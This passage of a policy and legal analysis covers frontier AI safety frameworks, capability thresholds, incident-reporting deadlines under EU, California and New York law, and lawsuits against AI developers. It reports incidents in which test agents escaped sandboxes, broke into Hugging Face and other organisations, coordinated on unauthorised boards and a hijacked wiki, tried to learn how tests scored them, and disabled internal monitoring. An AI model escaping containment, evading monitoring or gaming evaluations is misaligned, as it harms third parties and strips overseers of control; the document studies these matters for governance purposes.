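The research threshold changed again in April and July. Anthropic measures progress as "effective scaleup", which combines increases in compute with improvements in algorithms. If compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the result is a ninefold scaleup. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that the overall rate must rise for the threshold to be crossed. If progress would have slowed to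 a threefold scaleup without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 = 9, without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that steady progress does not signal the runaway acceleration it wants to detect. Another company could just as reasonably count this case as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the threshold now, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists, which appears to be a higher requirement. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification rather than a change of substance, but in its own changelog Anthropic describes it as a revision that better tracks the threat.

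A company can change the safeguards attached to a capability level without changing the level's definition. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay development also depend on what competitors do.

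These clauses are a good argument for putting thresholds in law. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, as Anthropic argues, but a statute would bind both. But if a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2023 levels, its law would now be outdated, because Anthropic has since concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future levels are too rigid.

### Proposals for common thresholds

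Anthropic's proposal is the most developed. Its policy pairs each of its four thresholds with an industry-wide standard. For instance, a developer whose model reached CB-1 would have to make a strong argument that use of the model or theft of its weights had not made individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Outside bodies would decide which developers must make such arguments and whether each argument was adequate. Countries would try to agree on standards of evidence.

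Review by an outside body would stop companies from judging their own risk assessments, but the hardest question would remain what counts as a good one. Anthropic concedes that different parties may disagree greatly about this. The outside body would need its own view of what makes an argument strong, and qualified people to apply it.

Security may be easier to standardise than capability. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, and several developers already refer to it. Anthropic thinks developers would need roughly level 4 at CB-2. According to the commentary on Google DeepMind's framework, the company has adopted a "Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Samwald and colleagues also cite RAND's report as guidance that companies can use to describe their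 protections. A shared scale at least lets a legislature see how far companies disagree.

A common capability level would need, among other things, a fixed baseline, which companies now set differently. If a law measured only what a model adds to the tools people already have, each new model would look harmless compared with the last. OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A statute would have to choose one date.

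The law would also have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's capabilities. METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies it compared address this. If two companies tested the same model against the same definition, the one that gave the model fewer tools or less time would report a lower capability level.

Someone other than the developer still needs to update the tests. The federal official proposed in the FRONTIER Act could do this through minimum requirements for frameworks. In Europe, the formal standards that will eventually supplement the Code could include common tiers. The AI Office already receives signatories' unredacted frameworks, so it can compare tiers that outsiders see only in summary.

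Biology is the obvious place to begin, because High and CB-1 already describe nearly the same ability. A law could define that ability, set the baseline, and require safeguards from any covered developer that could not rule it out. A common level for hacking would take more work because Anthropic's main policy has no hacking level. OpenAI still calls most of its own tiers for loss of control exploratory, so a law that adopted them would fix definitions that OpenAI expects to change.

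## Escalation and incident reporting when something goes wrong

A capability level is useful only if someone acts when a model reaches it. Companies use escalation protocols to arrange this, and the law also requires them to report certain incidents to the authorities. Both came under pressure in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

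### From an alarm to a decision

At OpenAI, a warning can reach management by two routes. In one, a test result goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which passes it to the company's leadership with a recommendation. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group can speed up its review if a danger develops quickly. The leadership can also decide without the group, and the board can reverse its decision.

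In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks for the EU.

The advisory group cannot stop a release by itself, and the people who can are also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. A board can correct a bad decision, but it depends on managers for much of its information.

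The other route begins with an incident. The alarm may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. OpenAI's staff then follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan:

1. They decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams.
2. A response team looks for the cause, works out how far the damage extends and contains it.
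3. OpenAI fixes the underlying problem and may review what went wrong.
4. It checks whether any law requires a report and, if so, sends one by the deadline.

OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Its public description of both plans gives no internal time limits and does not name the official who decides whether to report. It also puts the report near the end of the process, using information gathered during investigation and repair. Legal deadlines start earlier, when the company discovers the incident, so OpenAI may have to send a first report before it knows the cause. The initial sorting matters even more than the report's timing, because an event that staff do not recognise as an incident may never reach the people who check the reporting rules.

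### Mythos: a restriction without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS reported that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Defenders can use this ability to repair their software, but attackers who get the model first can use it to break in.

Anthropic's main safety policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so the decision to restrict Mythos seems to have come from management's judgement. Anthropic deserves credit for its caution, but the policy did not clearly require the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, California could hardly have accused it of ignoring such a threshold, and would have had to rely on the separate documents in which Anthropic deals with its legal duties.

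SB 53 did not require the restriction either, because it does not say who may use a new model.

It took the EU months to test Mythos because of American export controls imposed in June, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A regulator with the legal power to evaluate a model may still have to wait for another government to allow it.

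### Astra: 27 days from warning to release

OpenAI did have a capability level for hacking when it faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. The main dates come from its posts of August and September, including *Path to Astra* (2026), and from reports by Axios:

- **7 August:** OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements.
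- **18 August:** It reports preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical. It has also paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind is on hold.
- **28 August:** It ends the hold on that training run.
- **1 September:** It rates Astra Critical and says that only a small group of testers will get the model's full hacking abilities.
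- **3 September:** It begins releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It went beyond that promise in one respect, by restricting work on Astra more than three weeks before it rated the model Critical. But it did not stop all work, and outsiders would need to know which safeguards it had specified, and when, to judge whether it kept the promise. A company that decides when to rate a model Critical also decides when its strictest rule begins to apply.

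California probably could not have enforced this promise, because it is in the Preparedness Framework and not in the governance framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53. The state could point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, but OpenAI could answer that only the governance framework is its framework under SB 53. Until a court decides, it is safer to regard the August pauses as voluntary.

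The two companies also restricted different things. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos, while OpenAI let far more people use Astra but withheld its most dangerous abilities from most users. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users more of the benefit, but it works only if users cannot get around the safeguards.

### What each law counts as an incident

The Code turns the AI Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines of between two and fifteen days. California and New York set their own. These are the deadlines for the first report:

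| Law or code | What must have happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
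| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services |

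Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The shorter deadline for cyberattacks than for deaths makes sense because an attack can keep spreading while the company investigates it.

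The Code also covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention as such. That definition covers deaths, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a break-in that causes no serious damage.

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

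- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

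New York's amended law follows the same definition. Only the last item covers a warning sign, since the others apply once someone has been hurt or a disaster has happened.

Suppose developer A, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, discovers on 1 March 2027 that a thief has copied the weights of its best model. If A has signed the Code, it must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. It does not have to file an incident report with California or New York, since nobody has been hurt. On 20 April A learns that criminals have used the stolen copy in an attack that injured several people. It must now report to New York by 23 April and to California by 5 May, which is more than two months after it discovered the theft. If more injuries are imminent, A must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

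California's narrow definition spares companies and officials from handling large numbers of minor reports. But a thief can do the most harm while nobody knows about the theft, and an early report would give the state time to warn likely victims.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Agents running on these models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face.

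In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. They apparently did not intend to harm Hugging Face, but a company whose systems have been broken into still has to find the intruders and repair the damage.

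The dates matter for the legal deadlines. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

**The European Union.** A cyberattack on another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if the Act covered the models involved, it had until 25 July to send the AI Office a first report. Maarten Herbosch also concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Lawfare, 2026).

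European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have spoken to the Commission by 21 July, well within the five days. But Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes this briefing as voluntary, and a formal first report under the Code must contain specific information, such as the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The briefing shows that OpenAI didn't hide the attack from the Commission, but not that it had met this requirement.

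The Commission could not yet enforce the duty to report when OpenAI made its announcement, because the Commission's enforcement powers began twelve days later, on 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

California's SB 53 was in force, but it is much less clear that it required a report. No one is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the rule on models that deceive their developer. The state could argue that agents which coordinated on an unauthorised board were evading OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that they had broken through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI much, since the test was meant to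 measure hacking, not deception. The state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it could show all this, OpenAI should have reported to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August.

New York's RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. If it had been in force, OpenAI could have made the same arguments about the definition, but a deadline counted from 20 July would have expired on 23 July.

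OpenAI told the public about the largest incident so far, published a technical report, and let METR examine what the agents had done. Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from these disclosures, which none of the incident-reporting rules required.

### Incidents that nobody reported at once

Other incidents came to light more slowly. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, and used it to store results and leave messages for one another. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents also probed the site for security flaws.

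OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leadership had known about it for weeks by then, according to a Reuters investigation cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the incident "without undue delay".

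The delay may have been partly due to how OpenAI classified the event. It treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident and followed the usual procedure, but it treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, much like others it had already made public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the Code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. A model's misbehavior can therefore be a clear warning about a company's controls without triggering any reporting deadline.

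OpenAI said much the same in its own defence, writing in a post quoted by Euronews (2026) that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment". It promised to publish a framework for such disclosures within weeks and said it was working on this with government agencies around the world.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, doubts that a voluntary framework will be enough. He told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events, and that legislators should expand them so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it. He seems right that the laws would not cover the wiki incident, since nobody was hurt and it would be hard to show that the agents' behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

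OpenAI does not seem to have reported a third incident. In May its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv describes this as a failure to follow EU reporting rules, although it notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

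Anthropic and Google have also reported problems like OpenAI's. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

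These gaps of weeks or months show a weakness in every deadline in the table. In both Europe and California, the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report later than one that notices at once. Requiring good monitoring would be a better remedy than punishing companies for failing to report what they did not know, which would be unfair. The AI Act partly does this by requiring companies to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them.

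### Does the AI Act cover a model before release?

Most of these incidents happened during testing, and whether the AI Act applies to testing is disputed. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they are on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a September article in the New York Times, this exemption makes it unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face incident.

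The Commission thinks the Act does apply. It told Soares that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Regnier told AFP, more narrowly, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

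Parts of the text support this view. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise long before release. A company also could not properly assess a model's risks by the day of its release if it had no duty to begin earlier.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, disagree. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express. They want new liability rules that would let victims hold companies responsible. Yet Benifei also told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs and mainly lacks resources and political support. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant only models already on the market.

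Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. A model that has never been on the market is not yet a product in this sense, even if it has already broken into a real company's computers. Lawyers cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) go further and say the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

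The exemption does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a laboratory by accident and attacks a real website does not fit that definition.

Whether the law applies may therefore depend on facts that have little to do with the danger:

- **A model already on the EU market.** The exemption for work before release should not protect the company. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe when the attack on Hugging Face took place, its involvement gives the Commission its best argument.
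- **A model that the company releases later.** The Commission can argue that the duties applied all along, since testing was part of the model's lifecycle. A company could answer that it owed no report at the time.
- **A model that the company never releases.** Here the Commission's position is weakest. It could not withdraw the model from the market, because the model was never there.

OpenAI's governance framework has a similar limit. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight.

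California's SB 53 is clearer on this point. Its reporting duty covers any frontier model, released or not, and the report must state whether the incident was related to internal use. But it defines an incident so narrowly that few escapes will qualify. The European Code defines incidents broadly, though its reach is uncertain. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whether or not the model is on the market.

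### What the AI Office has asked

This argument continues, but the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

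The AI Office's questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this.

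In July, when providing documents was voluntary, OpenAI and Anthropic could decide how much to tell the Commission. A company can now be fined just for refusing a formal request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies replied.

On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

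*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected the EU, which models caused them and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator with complete incident reports would not need to ask how many incidents there were, so either the companies have not reported everything, or they and the Commission disagree about what they have to report.

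Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later, though some news outlets have described the current requests as an investigation.

She also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, but that requirement is in the voluntary Code, not in Article 55. If the commissioner in charge treats the Code's terms as law, companies that have not signed it may struggle to persuade her officials that internal tests alone are enough.

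### Who reads the answers?

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, but the New York Times reports that only about 40 of them work in its AI safety unit. The Commission announced 38 additional staff at the end of July. It can interview company employees during an investigation and has set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

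Forty people can read the replies from thirty companies, but checking them is harder. Officials might have to search the records of many thousands of agents to find out whether a company counted its incidents correctly, and they would need specialists who understand both the models and computer security. Benifei considers the staffing far too low for the risks, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the level of enforcement.

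Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including test results and the amount of compute a company has used. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

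Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months on, the AI Office has established that companies must answer its questions. It has not publicly decided whether OpenAI broke the law by failing to report the RubyGems incident. Every company would learn from a ruling how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

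### What California has received

California also has a reporting system, but the public can see very little of it because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from members of the public as well as from developers, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack even if OpenAI had no duty to do so.

From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the report may contain only anonymized and aggregated information. Until then, the state does not have to publish even the number of reports it has received. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from the state's records whether OpenAI considered the Hugging Face incident reportable under SB 53.

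The annual report may not settle the question either, because there are so few large frontier developers that the office may have to omit much to keep them anonymous. If it publishes a count of zero for 2026, legislators would at least know that agents can break into several organisations in one summer without anyone filing a report under California's law.

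## Whether early disclosure raises or lowers what the law expects

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He did not need an incident report to bring the case, which relies on older state laws against misleading business practices and public nuisances. One of his main allegations is that OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public. AI companies gave such assurances for years before any law required them to publish a safety framework. Early disclosure could lead legislators and courts to expect more of every developer, or lead developers to promise less.

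### When the law adopts company practice

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature describes publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had established voluntarily. Findings do not themselves create duties, but a court can use them to interpret the rest of a statute.

Three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the industry had "not yet coalesced around norms for transparency". Several companies published frameworks but disclosed very different amounts in them. California required what these companies had in common, a published framework, and left most of the content to each company.

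The EU's legal standard for testing AI models can rise without new legislation, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires tests that reflect the state of the art. The Code of Practice likewise requires signatories' evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art. Suppose developer A publishes a cheap test that shows whether a model is hiding its abilities. Developer B, a smaller rival, never promised to run such a test, but the AI Office could ask why B still uses an older one that misses the problem. B might answer that the new test doesn't suit its model, or that one company's method is not yet the state of the art. The AI Office has not published a decision showing how quickly one company's practice becomes a duty for the rest.

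Under SB 53, a company's framework binds only that company. If a company promises to run an expensive test, it must do so, but its competitors don't have to. A company that writes an ambitious framework therefore risks penalties for breaking it, without raising the standard for other companies unless legislators or courts later adopt it.

### Custom in negligence law

A person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue for negligence. The court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks at what others in the same trade do. Such custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

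The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale off New Jersey, and the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs' owner at fault, because a radio cost little and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

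An AI developer that skipped an important safety test could still lose a lawsuit even if it showed that its rivals skipped the test too. A plaintiff could also use a careful rival's system card to show that the test existed and was affordable. Disclosure by a few companies can therefore make it harder for others to defend doing less, even where no statute requires the test.

A company's own policy may also count against it. American courts often let a jury consider a defendant's internal safety rules, though breaking one does not automatically prove negligence. If it did, companies would be penalized for setting themselves a higher standard than the law requires.

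Plaintiffs have begun to bring negligence claims against OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida included one in a suit over ChatGPT filed on 1 June 2026. A private plaintiff also claims "negligent undertaking" in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care. It could suit safety frameworks well, since a company that promises to watch for a danger may lead others to stop watching for it. But the argument is untested for frontier frameworks, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused an injury.

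### Published promises and deception law

A company can break the law on deception even if nobody is physically hurt. Roughly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Many of those companies had no legal duty to publish a policy, but once they published one, they could not mislead customers about following it. Voluntary safety frameworks raise much the same issue.

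California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

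The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One defendant would need to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state brings neither of its two claims directly under SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

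OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Some of OpenAI's own disclosures now appear in the case against it. The company told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cites OpenAI's reports that agents had disabled monitoring inside the company and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might see this as a reason to publish less, but saying little also carries risk, since Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas largely with material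 that was already public.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties. Public Citizen and three other organisations are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, as set out in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, which may be hard for an advocacy group to show.

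On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. It concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October, the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Infobae also reports that the inquiry includes METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents.

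The FTC can use the marketing material to compare what companies told customers with what they did. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He also said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own, which would make it harder for a company to blame a "rogue" model.

The FTC has not said that it will treat a safety framework as a promise to consumers. Doing so could be difficult, because few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons. The agency would have a stronger case if business customers relied on a company's claims about secure testing. By early November it had not announced legal action against either company.

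### Did company practice shape the laws?

Early disclosure can have raised the legal standard only if legislators responded to it, and they may have had other sources. In its August 2026 comparison of nine frameworks, CSIS considered whether American states were copying Europe through a "Brussels effect", the European Union's ability to spread its rules beyond its borders. CSIS concluded that the nine texts had mostly "coevolved", with governments, companies and researchers influencing one another between late 2023 and 2025.

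Many of the same people took part in the EU and US processes. Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead writers of California's expert report, was also a vice chair of the transparency group for the EU's Code. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and began work on the Code shortly after Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave their views in both processes, as did many of the same civil society groups, some of which shared philanthropic funders.

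Governments also contributed ideas. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a month after Anthropic's first safety policy, introduced the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the state bills adopted it to define which models they cover, and the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark but settled on a lower figure. Much of what the laws require developers to do, however, came from companies and METR.

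The laws also leave out some of what companies had promised:

| Practice or rule | Earlier source | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | METR's proposal and company policies | Required in California, New York and Illinois |
| Compute threshold | Biden's executive order | Adopted in most state bills, and at a lower level in the EU |
| Protection of model weights | METR's proposal and company policies | Covered in all nine texts except Anthropic's proposal |
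| No release if the risk is too high | Company policies and the Seoul commitments | Included in the EU's Code but dropped from New York's law |
| Full shutdown of a model | SB 1047 | Dropped from later state bills |

Companies' early promises do not always become law. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit not to release models that pose too great a risk, and four more joined later, but American legislators required companies to write and publish documents and let them decide whether to withhold a model. CSIS thinks bans on releasing such models failed because industry opposed them and legislators worried that they were too prescriptive. Anthropic restricted Mythos in line with its Seoul promise, but CSIS notes that no authority could have forced it to do so.

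CSIS shows that the texts are similar and that their authors had a good deal of contact, but it cannot show what legislators would have written if companies had published nothing. It also chose texts on the same subject, including a proposal that Anthropic had written to influence the debate, so some similarity was likely from the start.

### Has SB 53 become the standard text?

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California had found wording that could pass, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it. For example, California's legislature added a requirement for outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached Newsom. New York's bill originally contained one too, but legislators took it out after fierce opposition. The Massachusetts bill also makes such evaluations optional.

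Bommasani and colleagues warned that early policy choices can shape later ones for a long time, as they did for the internet. If SB 53 became the usual starting point for other states, their legislators would have to justify every additional duty, and the industry could point to a law it already knew how to follow.

But SB 53 also raised some standards. Earlier American bills set the threshold for a catastrophic incident at 100 deaths. California lowered it to 50, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed. California was also the first of these states to include loss of control over a model. Other states could still go further than California's text, as Illinois did by requiring yearly audits.

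Lock-in is also only one explanation for the resemblance. State legislators coordinated their bills and heard from many of the same companies, so New York might have ended up with a similar law anyway. CSIS says only that the pattern "may reflect" lock-in. It seems clear that SB 53 became a common reference point, but less clear that it stopped stronger laws from passing.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

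SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid promises they may later want to break. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 looks at first like an example.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, drops the commitment to pause regardless of what others do. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 instead relies on Risk Reports about the company's models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

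SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier, but Anthropic gave reasons for the change that would apply even without the law. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The warnings from tests had also been too unclear to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic also thought a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

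The timing is also weak evidence because Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, before California could enforce anything. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to lower some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 before the Act took effect, so the state would probably have struggled to enforce a pause pledge in the company's voluntary policy.

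Competition therefore explains Anthropic's decision better than fear of penalties does. But SB 53 did nothing to preserve the pledge, because it does not even require a company to explain why it drops a promise from a voluntary policy.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

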